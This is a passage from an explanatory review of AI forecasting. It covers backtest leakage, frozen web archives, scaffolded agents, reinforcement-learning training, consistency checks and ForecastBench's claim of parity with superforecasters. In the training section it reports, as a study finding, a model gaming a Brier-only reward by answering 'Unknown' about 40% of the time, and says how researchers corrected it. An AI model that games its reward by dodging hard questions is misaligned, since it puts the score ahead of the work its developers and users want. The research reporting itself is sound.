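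Some users suspected that the articles made little difference. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI forecasting bots incoming*, one reported asking the bot whether China would land people on the moon before 2050, then asking ChatGPT the same question without any articles, and getting 85% from both. This test doesn't rule out an effect from leaks in the search results, because no article could reveal the answer to a question about the future. Articles may have mattered much more on past questions, where some could contain the answer.

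Halawi, who had led the earlier study, raised two further objections. The first was that GPT-4o had information about events after its supposed cutoff of October 2023. For example, it could report that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened in late October 2023 and was the subject of a Metaculus question. This is weak evidence if the cutoff meant the end of the month, but it shows how easily a test can go wrong when nobody outside the company knows exactly where the training data ends.

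The second was that the result did not hold up on other questions. Halawi ran the team's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, a gap about as large as the one between the bot and someone who always answers 50%. Recalibration had improved the bot's original score by only 0.0065, so leaving it out probably wouldn't explain the difference. The new questions were harder, judging by the crowd's score, which may have widened the gap. Halawi posted the result informally on Twitter, and one LessWrong commenter wanted someone else to check it before trusting it. Still, it is the best evidence about the bot's accuracy outside the original test, and it points strongly against the claim.

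Other users found answers that no careful forecaster would give. The bot put the chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 at 35%, and before 2040 at only 30%. It gave two Californian teams a 15% chance of meeting in the 2025 NBA finals, which is impossible because all the Californian teams play in the same conference. Phan and colleagues had acknowledged that the bot's probabilities were not always consistent and that it did poorly on very recent events. A few bad answers are weak evidence of its average accuracy, but they make it harder to believe that it had matched a crowd by reasoning well.

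Metaculus invited the team to enter the bot in its tournament for AI forecasters, a live test that could have settled the dispute, and offered to cover the cost of running it. Hendrycks continued to defend the claim, while users of the prediction market Manifold bet heavily that the report had substantive flaws.

At the time, FutureSearch thought that AI could forecast better than average or even experienced people, but that no autonomous system was likely to be close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users. Silver's guess may turn out to be even further off than the team's. Dominus (2026) recounts in *The Copier Line* that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters.

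### How answers leak into a test

Testing forecasters on future events avoids leakage, but live questions take weeks or months to resolve, so developers would have to wait that long to learn whether each change had helped. Systems tested in different months also face different questions. Backtesting gives results immediately and lets every system forecast the same events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that backtest results are hard to trust because information about outcomes can leak in so many ways, and that good results may not carry over to real forecasting.

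Apart from the model's own memory, the most obvious way for later information to leak into a forecast is through retrieved pages, as with Habryka's article. Even if an article hasn't changed, the page may have a sidebar with newer headlines.

Search rankings are harder to deal with, because they can leak the answer even when every result predates the event. Suppose ten old articles predicted an invasion and ten dismissed the idea. If the invasion happens, people will link to the articles that were right, which will rise in the search results. A forecaster that reads only the top five may then see five predictions of an invasion, all with genuine dates, and give a high probability.

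Questions can also give away the answer. Some researchers have language models write questions from news articles that report the outcome, and the answer can slip into the wording. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that in one such set, OpenForesight, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing. Even a well-worded question can hint at the outcome. For example, a question about whether a minister will resign may have been written only because the minister resigned.

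Telling a model to ignore anything it learned after a given date did not solve the memory problem in a 2026 test. A researcher might write, "It is 1 March 2024. Use only what you could have known on that date." *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this kind of instruction with nine models and 470 Metaculus questions. If it worked, each model should have done equally well on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, but *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a 52% gap in Brier scores.

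Some of that gap could come from differences between the earlier and later questions. But there is good reason to expect the instruction to fail, because it changes what the model writes without removing what it has learned. A model trained on hundreds of articles about a candidate's victory may avoid mentioning the victory and still give more weight to the arguments for that candidate, as people do in hindsight.

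### Testing only on what came after training

The more reliable solution is to choose questions that resolved after the model's training ended. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used this approach to see how much memory affects scores. Six models answered 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without searching the web. About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025. On the later questions, four of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Giving every question the same probability, equal to how often the answer was yes, would have scored about 0.216.

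The Claude models did worse on the earlier questions, with scores of 0.196 to 0.220, even though they might have remembered the outcomes. The later questions seem to have been easier. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose training had ended before any of the events, also did better on them, by 0.021 and 0.030. The Claude models improved by 0.010 to 0.031, and only one of them clearly improved less than Alibaba's models. If the Claude models had remembered many of the earlier outcomes, they should have improved less than Alibaba's, because they would have lost that advantage on the later questions.

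However, the split between earlier and later events was not clean. Three of the four Claude models have training cutoffs after June 2025, one as late as January 2026, so their training data may cover some of the later events. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.1, has a cutoff of March 2025 and had the best score, 0.183, which suggests that the other three gained little from the later data. Many Polymarket questions are obscure, and their answers may appear in the training data once or not at all. Li and colleagues did find signs of memorization on the questions with the most betting. For the Claude models, these were no harder than obscure questions in the earlier period but were harder in the later one. Memorization may therefore matter most for prominent events, which include most of those the 2021 proposal suggested using.

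### Freezing the web

Several groups have also closed off the search engine by returning to Autocast's idea of a fixed archive, on a much larger scale. In October 2025, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues wrote questions and saved about 10,000 web pages for each one (*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, 2026). The questions resolved by the end of December, and AI agents can now search the saved pages as though it were still October. On 1,417 questions, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.131, compared with 0.143 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.151 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.165 for xAI's Grok 4.20, which missed some of the questions.

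The benchmark has enough questions to detect a difference of 0.004 between two agents. FiveThirtyNine led the crowd by less than half that much, on an eighth as many questions.

A frozen archive doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so it goes out of date as new models appear. When Liptay and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, its forecasts seemed to draw on later knowledge. Their search tool may also leak later information through its rankings. According to Wang and colleagues, it orders the saved pages using live Google results, and its developers acknowledge the problem.

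Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, avoided this by building their own archive and search tool. The archive held 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, and models could search only those from before the forecast date, which was the day before each betting market closed. Searching still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine fairly small models tested, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.234 to 0.179. This suggests that earlier systems' gains from searching did not come only from information published after the forecast date. Searching made forecasts worse where Reddit had only speculation.

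But Ye and colleagues chose the questions with hindsight. From 3,427 resolved markets, they kept only those where Reddit posts had strongly supported the side that later won, then picked 216 to balance the outcomes and cover a range of topics. A model that simply trusted the posts would do well on these questions. The experiment shows that models can use good evidence, but it probably overstates how much searching helps on ordinary questions.

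Wang and colleagues give a better estimate in a benchmark called FABench. It has 287 questions, all asked as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from economic statistics to elections. Agents can search the live web and an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before that date. A separate language model checks each live page and withholds any that contain later material or have an unclear date. This model has no access to the question or the answer, so it can't favor pages that support the correct answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it recheck 3,087 pages more carefully, it found 14 that it had wrongly let through.

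They could then compare agents that used only the archive, which can't contain later news, with agents that also used the web. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 0.209 with no search, 0.180 with the archive and 0.173 with both. Across the eight models, the archive alone gave about four fifths of the total improvement, so most of the benefit of searching doesn't come from leaks of later news. The remaining fifth could come from leaks or from useful pages that the archive lacks, and it was too small to distinguish from chance for any single model.

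Without search, every model did worse than the market on the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price. With search, the best agents did about as well as the market, and three scored slightly higher. This result is far better controlled than FiveThirtyNine's, but 54 questions are too few to rank forecasters whose scores are this close. On 76 of the 287 questions, the agents' average score was worse than they would have got by always answering 50%, with or without search. One of these questions was about a film's opening weekend, which every published forecast had overestimated. The agents found these forecasts and repeated the mistake.

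Good backtest results seem to carry over to live forecasting to some extent. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists several systems that did well on live questions after their developers ran strict backtests. One of them, the forecaster built by Alur and colleagues, scored 0.1002 on 64 live market questions in August 2025, though that was too few questions to tell whether it was better or worse than the market. But the review also found that developers who never backtest have remained competitive.

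## How a current AI forecaster works and is trained

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander described a test of an AI forecaster in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and Alexander asked the system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, taking five minutes and costing $8. It came from FutureSearch, which had disputed FiveThirtyNine's results two years earlier.

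Systems like this usually consist of an ordinary language model inside a scaffold, a program that directs the model's searching and reasoning and combines its answers. Alur and colleagues describe in detail the scaffold of the AIA Forecaster, which they built at a laboratory of the hedge fund Bridgewater. The forecasting company Cassi has outlined the scaffold of its own system, which later led the rankings on the public benchmark ForecastBench. The two scaffolds work in similar ways, and the colds question can illustrate the steps.

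### From a question to a probability

In Cassi's system, a language model first writes sub-questions and search queries, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. For a question about colds, the sub-questions might be how many viruses cause colds, how far vaccine research has come, whether healthy people would use a nasal spray every day, and who counts cases.

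Newer forecasters differ most from those of 2024 in how they search. Halawi and colleagues' system wrote a few queries, collected the results and made a forecast from them. The AIA Forecaster uses agents, which are copies of the model that can use tools and choose their own next step. Each agent reads the results of one query before deciding on another. Two minutes into the colds question, FutureSearch's system had read 16 websites and was looking into whether an air-cleaning standard could spread to ordinary homes, a possibility that a fixed list of queries might well have missed.

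Cassi's system then filters out pages that are irrelevant or out of date. In a backtest, the developers also have to keep out pages that are too recent. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, and the leaks changed their score by less than 1% even under pessimistic assumptions.

The forecaster also needs a starting point, usually the rate at which similar events have happened. FutureSearch's system, for example, cited the failure of 50 years of work on cold vaccines. It also reported that infections with rhinoviruses, a common cause of colds, fell only modestly during the COVID lockdowns and soon rebounded.

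Mantic, another forecasting company, gives its model a more formal way to turn such evidence into a number, described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. The model describes several scenarios, gives each a weight, and estimates when the event would happen in each one. With invented numbers, the model might give a 10% weight to a scientific breakthrough and a 90% weight to slow progress. If colds had a 50% chance of halving by 2040 in the first scenario and a 2% chance in the second, the forecast would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 7%.

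A single run of this process is unreliable because an agent may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate, so the AIA Forecaster runs ten agents separately on each question. In the version that Bastani and colleagues describe, Cassi used two models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

Alur and colleagues combine the agents' forecasts using a supervisor that looks for points on which the agents disagree and runs new searches to settle them. For example, if one agent assumed that the government counts colds and another assumed that nobody does, the supervisor could look it up. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new forecast if the confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average of the agents' forecasts. The supervisor did better than a model that read all the forecasts and decided on one itself. That model gave too much weight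 to unusual opinions and did worse than a plain average.

Cassi also has a model read the reasoning behind the forecasts and produce a final forecast. If the question comes from a prediction platform and the final forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews the forecast again. This review improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, but it can't help with questions that have no market.

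The AIA Forecaster's last step is Platt scaling, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. Cassi leaves this step out because it found that current models are already broadly calibrated. Platt scaling appears to be becoming less useful. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two earlier tournaments, but it made Yuan and colleagues' newer forecaster slightly worse.

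### How much each step helps

On 498 ForecastBench questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076, and the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question scored 0.1110. If the two were equally accurate, a gap like this would appear by chance about 15% of the time, so the test doesn't show that either is more accurate. Unlike FiveThirtyNine's developers, Alur and colleagues also tried recalibrating the human forecasts, and their system still scored better even with the adjustment that most improved the superforecasters' score.

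They also tested several kinds of search on these questions, using two commercial search providers that they did not name. These scores are averages of the agents' forecasts, without the supervisor or recalibration:

| Search | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1230 |
| Provider B, fixed queries | 0.1217 |
| Provider B, agents choose queries | 0.1182 |
| Provider A, fixed queries | 0.1174 |
| Provider A, agents choose queries | 0.1140 |

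Letting the agents choose their queries helped with both providers, while the weakest kind of search was hardly better than no search. This may be one reason earlier studies found that search didn't help.

Another reason is that some of those studies gave their models the market price, which already reflects much of the news. On the 76 questions from prediction markets, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.116 with neither search nor prices, 0.103 with prices alone, 0.085 with search alone and 0.075 with both. Repeating the market price would have scored 0.096. The superforecasters scored 0.074 on these questions, so the system came close to them only when it had both search and prices. Few of the questions that worried Hendrycks and colleagues, such as whether an adversary will escalate a crisis, have an active market with a useful price.

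Alur and colleagues then tested the AIA Forecaster on a harder set of 1,610 questions, drawn from 322 busy markets on politics, economics and technology. It scored 0.126 without access to prices, while the market scored 0.111. A blend that gave the market about two thirds of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. The system's forecasts therefore contained information that the market price lacked, even though the system was less accurate overall.

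Search made a far larger difference in the live test of August 2025 than in the backtest. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, compared with 0.1111 for the market. Without search, it would have done better by answering 50% every time. The underlying model's training had ended more than a year earlier, and recent news probably decided many of these markets. But 64 questions are too few to show how much search helps in general. The researchers also compared 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open with the market prices. The average squared distance from the price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. This is further evidence that search helps, though a forecast close to the market price can still be wrong.

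Before recalibration, the supervisor improved the score only slightly, from 0.1140 for the plain average of ten forecasts to 0.1125. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for the recalibrated plain average and the full system, so it is unclear whether the supervisor contributed to their main result.

A much simpler design has also done well. For ForecastBench, xAI gave each question and some standard search tools to a preview of its Grok 4.20 model, then averaged eight forecasts. This tied with Cassi's pipeline in early 2026. Cassi has since moved ahead by improving how its system gathers and organizes information, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but its basic design has stayed much the same.

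### Training on outcomes

The AIA Forecaster's developers did not train its language model to forecast. Developers can train a model to forecast with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward comes from scoring the model's forecasts with a rule such as the Brier score, on questions whose answers are available to the developers but not to the model.

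The model answers each question several times, and the training compares the answers with one another. Suppose it gives forecasts of 20%, 40% and 60%, and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, averaging 0.39. The 60% forecast did better than average, so the training makes the reasoning behind it more likely in future and the reasoning behind the 20% forecast less likely.

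On a single question this may be a bad lesson, because 20% could have been the sensible forecast for an event that happened by luck. Over thousands of questions the luck tends to cancel out. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, a model's expected reward is highest when it gives the probability that its evidence supports.

The standard version of the method, group relative policy optimization, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can change the forecast that training favors. Suppose the true probability is 10% and the model forecasts 5%, 10% and 15%. The three squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.073 if the event happens and 0.008 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers makes non-events count about nine times more relative to events, so training pulls the forecasts towards about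 1% instead of 10%.

Ye and colleagues compared results with and without the division and found that it made forecasts too extreme and worsened their Brier scores. It hardly changed how often the model's highest-probability answer was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

Training also needs far more questions than people have written for forecasting sites. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles. (One later question written this way was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.) Automated checks then removed questions that were ambiguous, gave away the answer or had numerical answers, which left about 52,000. Training a model on the unfiltered questions made it worse at forecasting.

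These questions had no list of options, so the model had to produce its own answer and give a confidence level. Rewarding only correctness made it badly overconfident. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence about 40% of the time. Under that rule, a correct answer given with 5% confidence earns only about 0.1 points, so guessing at hard questions added little reward. Chandak and colleagues then added a full point to the Brier-based reward for every correct answer, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

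The finished model, OpenForecaster, has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On 302 new questions, it got a better Brier score than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is about fifteen times larger. However, several larger models gave the right answer more often.

Other developers have trained the larger models themselves. The forecasting company Lightning Rod worked with Philip Tetlock and another academic on a study of gpt-oss-120b, which Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Mantic trained the same model with its own research system, and Ye and colleagues trained the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. The scores use different questions and scales, so each row needs its own baseline:

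| Study | Training questions | Before | After | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (Brier, lower is better) | 7,076 | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.204 for always giving the average rate |
| Thinking Machines, with Mantic (rescaled log score, higher is better) | about 10,000 | 38.6 | 45.8 | 22.3 for always giving an earlier tournament's average rate |
| Ye and colleagues (Brier on a 0-to-2 scale, lower is better) | 1,028, most at several dates | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.771 for treating all answers as equally likely |

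The gains are large compared with these baselines. Turtel and colleagues' model was 0.018 better than the simple guess before training and 0.039 better afterwards. Mantic's trained model slightly outscored Google's Gemini 3 Pro. However, the test questions came from spring 2025 and some of the training questions from as late as December 2025, so the model may have learned something during training about how the tested events turned out.

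Most of the improvement seems to come from probabilities that better match how often events happen. In Turtel and colleagues' study, calibration error fell by almost half, from 0.110 to 0.057. The model improved less at telling apart events that happened and events that didn't. Given one of each, it assigned the higher probability to the event that happened 75% of the time, up from 72%.

Ye and colleagues could measure this more directly because they had trained their model to search as well as forecast. They collected the articles it found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set. The articles found after training improved every model's score by 0.011 to 0.016. But given the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. It still scored 0.035 better with no articles, so much of what it had learned was a better default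 level of confidence.

Better calibration helps anyone acting on a forecast, but it adds no new information about the world. Mantic's results also suggest that training can't replace research. Without the company's research and forecasting tools, training raised the model's score by 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached the score that the untrained model had with them. Even Ye and colleagues' trained model was well behind the betting markets, which gave the correct answer about one and a half times the probability that the model did, as a geometric average.

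Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also made OpenForecaster better calibrated on general tests of science and factual knowledge, which could help it flag questions it can't answer reliably. They hope that training forecasters on a larger scale will improve skills needed for general intelligence, but that improvement would be the kind of capabilities externality that Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about.

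### Making related forecasts agree

A forecaster can be accurate on average and still give contradictory forecasts. Yuan and colleagues use the example of a candidate who may win an election by at least 1% of the vote or by at least 5%. A win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the larger win can't be more likely. But a system that answers the two questions separately may give the larger win a higher probability, and an official who sees both forecasts has no way to know which one to trust.

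Yuan and colleagues check three rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- If exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities must add up to 100%.
- If one event implies another, it can't be the more likely of the two.

They measure inconsistency by how far the forecasts break each rule. If a system gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning, the total is 10 points too high, for a squared error of 0.01. Their forecaster, which used GPT-5.1 with search, had an average squared error of 0.047 on such pairs, meaning the totals were typically about 22 percentage points off from 100%.

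Another measure treats the forecasts as prices. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate wins, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 otherwise. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and return $1. The larger this guaranteed loss, the less consistent the forecasts. Chandak and colleagues report that training improved OpenForecaster by 44% on measures of this kind for questions running up to 2028. However, *OpenForecaster*, a post about the model, gives an overall improvement of only 15%, and shows that forecasts for events and their opposites became 46% less consistent after training on separate outcomes.

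Changing forecasts to make them consistent is easy but doesn't always make them more accurate. If a system gives 70% for a win by at least 1% and 80% for a win by at least 5%, the smallest correction sets both to 75%. This makes the good forecast worse if only the 80% was wrong. Yuan and colleagues used this method to remove every contradiction, but the Brier score improved by only 2.8%. When they had a language model without special training reconcile the forecasts, it also removed every contradiction, but the Brier score got 4% worse.

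Their own method uses the reasoning behind the forecasts. For each question, a language model writes related questions, such as the opposite event and wider or narrower versions of the same event. The forecaster answers them all, then a smaller model reads the answers and the reasoning and revises each forecast. The researchers trained this smaller model to be accurate and consistent without moving too far from the original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

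A contradiction shows that something is wrong, and the reasoning helps locate the error. Part of the gain probably came from having several forecasts, since averaging ten separate runs improved the score by 6.6%. But averaging removed only about half of the inconsistency.

Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who gives 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite always satisfies the rule that the two probabilities add up to 100%, but those forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Still, people can check consistency on the day of the forecast, which makes it one of the few tests available for events that are decades away.

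### Colds in 2040

Alexander couldn't check the 7% forecast until 2040, so he compared it with other forecasts. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

The agreement offers limited reassurance that FutureSearch's answer didn't come from one bad search or an odd run. It also suggests that $8 buys roughly the answer a skilled forecaster would give, which would normally take longer and cost much more.

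But the three forecasts may share the same mistakes. AI forecasters often run on the same few models and read the same articles. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro make such similar predictions that combining them helps little. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents agreed about a film's opening weekend because they had all found the same overestimates. If experts are too gloomy about cold vaccines, all three forecasters could be as well. Alexander doesn't say whether the superforecaster had seen the AI answers before giving hers.

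FutureSearch's explanation also shows how easily the number could have been different. It lists a chain of requirements but gives no probability for any of them: the science must work, the project must keep to a tight schedule, people must adopt the results, and someone must be able to measure the change. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the forecast is about 6%. With 60% for each step it is 13%, and with 40% it is under 3%. Recalibration could change the number even more. If 7% were a raw forecast, the AIA Forecaster's formula would turn it into about 1%, and nobody knows whether a formula chosen for short-term questions suits one about 2040.

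These systems have been tested almost entirely on questions that resolve soon. Turtel and colleagues used questions that looked 7 to 90 days ahead. FutureSearch did most of its development on questions that had already resolved (*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future*, 2026). These tests can't show whether skill at judging if a law will pass by March carries over to judging medical progress over 14 years.

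Even in 2040, researchers may not be able to tell whether 7% was a good forecast. As FutureSearch's system pointed out, the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so there is no reliable source for the answer. And if colds clearly don't halve, forecasts of 7% and 2% will get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.005 and 0.0004. To show that 7% was too high, researchers would need about 40 separate questions like this one, all forecast at 7% and all resolving "no".

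Alexander trusted the systems less when their answer was unwelcome. He asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. His movement was spending heavily to bring such a treaty about. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander decided that the question was probably too different from those the systems had forecast well, but admitted that this was "a bad look". His reason is a good one, but it applies to the colds question too. The two forecasts also differ more than they seem to, since the second is more than twice the first.

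To decide whether to give money, the philanthropists also need to know how much their project would raise the chance of halving colds, which neither forecast shows. That takes two conditional forecasts, one with the project and one without it. Alur and colleagues built their system only for unconditional yes-or-no questions, and wrote that conditional ones would need significant further work. In the meantime, the philanthropists could learn more by asking about steps whose outcomes will be known sooner, such as whether one of the project's treatments will enter a large clinical trial by 2030.

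## ForecastBench and the claim of parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. Its evidence came from ForecastBench, which uses only questions about the future and so avoids the leaks that undermined FiveThirtyNine's test. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts two years earlier, on different questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 and had published no results from it by early December. In late November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July announcement as evidence of parity in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

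### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that collects new questions every night and draws a fresh set every two weeks. Each set now has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which the program writes by filling in templates with regularly updated data, such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of protests. One example from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the past year (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

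The other half, "market questions", come from four websites where people bet on or forecast events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One in the same round was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Each question comes with the website's price or crowd forecast from the day the program draws up the set, ten days before forecasts are due.

Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years away. The market and dataset halves count equally towards the overall score. AI teams get 24 hours to answer all the questions, which is too little time for people to do it by hand.

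The human forecasts come from a single exercise in July 2024. Over nine days, 39 superforecasters answered questions from a set of 200. Each had 20 questions chosen at random and could later answer more. They worked alone for about the first half of that time, then saw one another's forecasts and reasoning and could discuss them. On average, eight of them answered each question, and the benchmark uses their median forecast. The researchers also surveyed 500 members of the public.

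The superforecasters clearly won, with a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public's median forecast and 0.122 for the best of 17 language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best model that did not receive the websites' forecasts scored 0.136. The models were even further behind on questions about pairs of events, such as whether both would happen. The best model scored 0.130 on these, while the superforecasters would have scored 0.076 if the researchers had multiplied their probabilities for the two events.

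The superforecasters' 0.096 is the average of their scores on dataset questions (0.118) and market questions (0.074). The AIA Forecaster's developers gave 0.1110 for what appear to be the same forecasts, because they counted every forecast equally and 422 of the 498 were on dataset questions. Many of the 498 forecasts were for the same question at different dates, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts on 498 separate questions would be. Someone who wrongly expects protests in Niger to fall may be wrong about next week, next month and next quarter.

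### From a clear gap to parity

In October 2025 the institute opened the benchmark to outside teams, who could use search tools, extra training or anything else that helped. The superforecasters still led, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The public's forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected AI to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

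By March 2026 the expected date had slipped to 2027. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds put it at March 2027 on the old scoring scale and May 2027 on a new one. The two dates differ because progress that is linear on one scale is curved on the other. Most forecasters in a survey that the institute published in February expected later dates. The median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert thought 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

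In July the institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or submissions from xAI (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Cassi and one anonymous entry also scored better than the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considered this important because market questions often require judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up data and base rates, which language models do very well.

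On dataset questions alone, 17 submissions outranked the superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard. That leaderboard ranks a system after about ten days, while the main one does so after 50, and early rankings can change. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April.

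The institute warned that bridging the gap from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that the margins of error overlap a lot. It thought the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### What a p-value of 0.41 means

To calculate Cassi's p-value, the institute assumed that Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, then estimated how often chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one. It would do so 41% of the time, so the gap is little evidence of a real difference. But the high p-value isn't good evidence of equality either, because a test with too few questions will often give a high p-value even when one forecaster is better.

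Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ten tosses will most likely give six heads. A fair coin gives six or more heads 38% of the time, so the p-value is 0.38 even though the coin is biased. With 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the coin would be easy to tell from a fair one.

Showing that two forecasters are about equal requires a different test. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and check whether the data rule out anything larger. If they set the margin too wide, this test is also worthless, as in Schoenegger and colleagues' comparison of twelve language models with a crowd. The institute's July post includes no such test.

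Figures from Dominus, who wrote *The Copier Line* under that pseudonym, allow a rough calculation for market questions. Cassi led the superforecasters by 0.0047. The 95% margin of error was about 0.017 for each, or about 0.024 for the difference if the errors are independent, so Cassi could be anywhere from 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. In October 2025, the superforecasters also led GPT-4.5 by 0.020 across all questions combined, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the rate Bastani and colleagues measured.

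More AI forecasts can't narrow that range much, because the superforecasters' score comes from the 57 of their 90 market questions that have resolved. Even if researchers knew Cassi's accuracy exactly, uncertainty about the superforecasters' accuracy would leave a margin of about 0.017 either way.

Hundreds of systems have also taken part, so the best score probably owes something to luck. One respondent to the February survey wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". But luck doesn't easily explain why several separate companies all got close. There is also some support from outside ForecastBench. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters' lead over bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament was too small to be statistically significant. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who had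 written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, now thinks they are close, though he has been working with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the comparison sets a single model against the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This favors the humans, since a system that really matches the median of eight superforecasters is probably better than most of the eight.

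### Comparing answers to different questions

On the 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters did better than the market price, scoring 0.0830 to its 0.1003. The market price averages 0.0769 across all the benchmark's resolved market questions, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' score because their questions were harder than average.

The institute therefore compares each forecaster with the market on the questions that the forecaster answered. Dominus traced the calculation through the institute's public code, using figures from August 2026:

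1. Subtract the market's score from the superforecasters' score on the same questions: 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. A negative number means that they beat the market.
2. Add the market's average score across all questions, which turns the difference back into something like an ordinary Brier score: −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596.
3. Convert this to the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6.

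Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the Brier Index in March 2026 because people found Brier scores hard to interpret. Higher is better, 100 is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 50. A forecaster would get 75.6 by giving a 75.6% chance to every event that happened and 24.4% to every event that didn't, which is different from being right 75.6% of the time.

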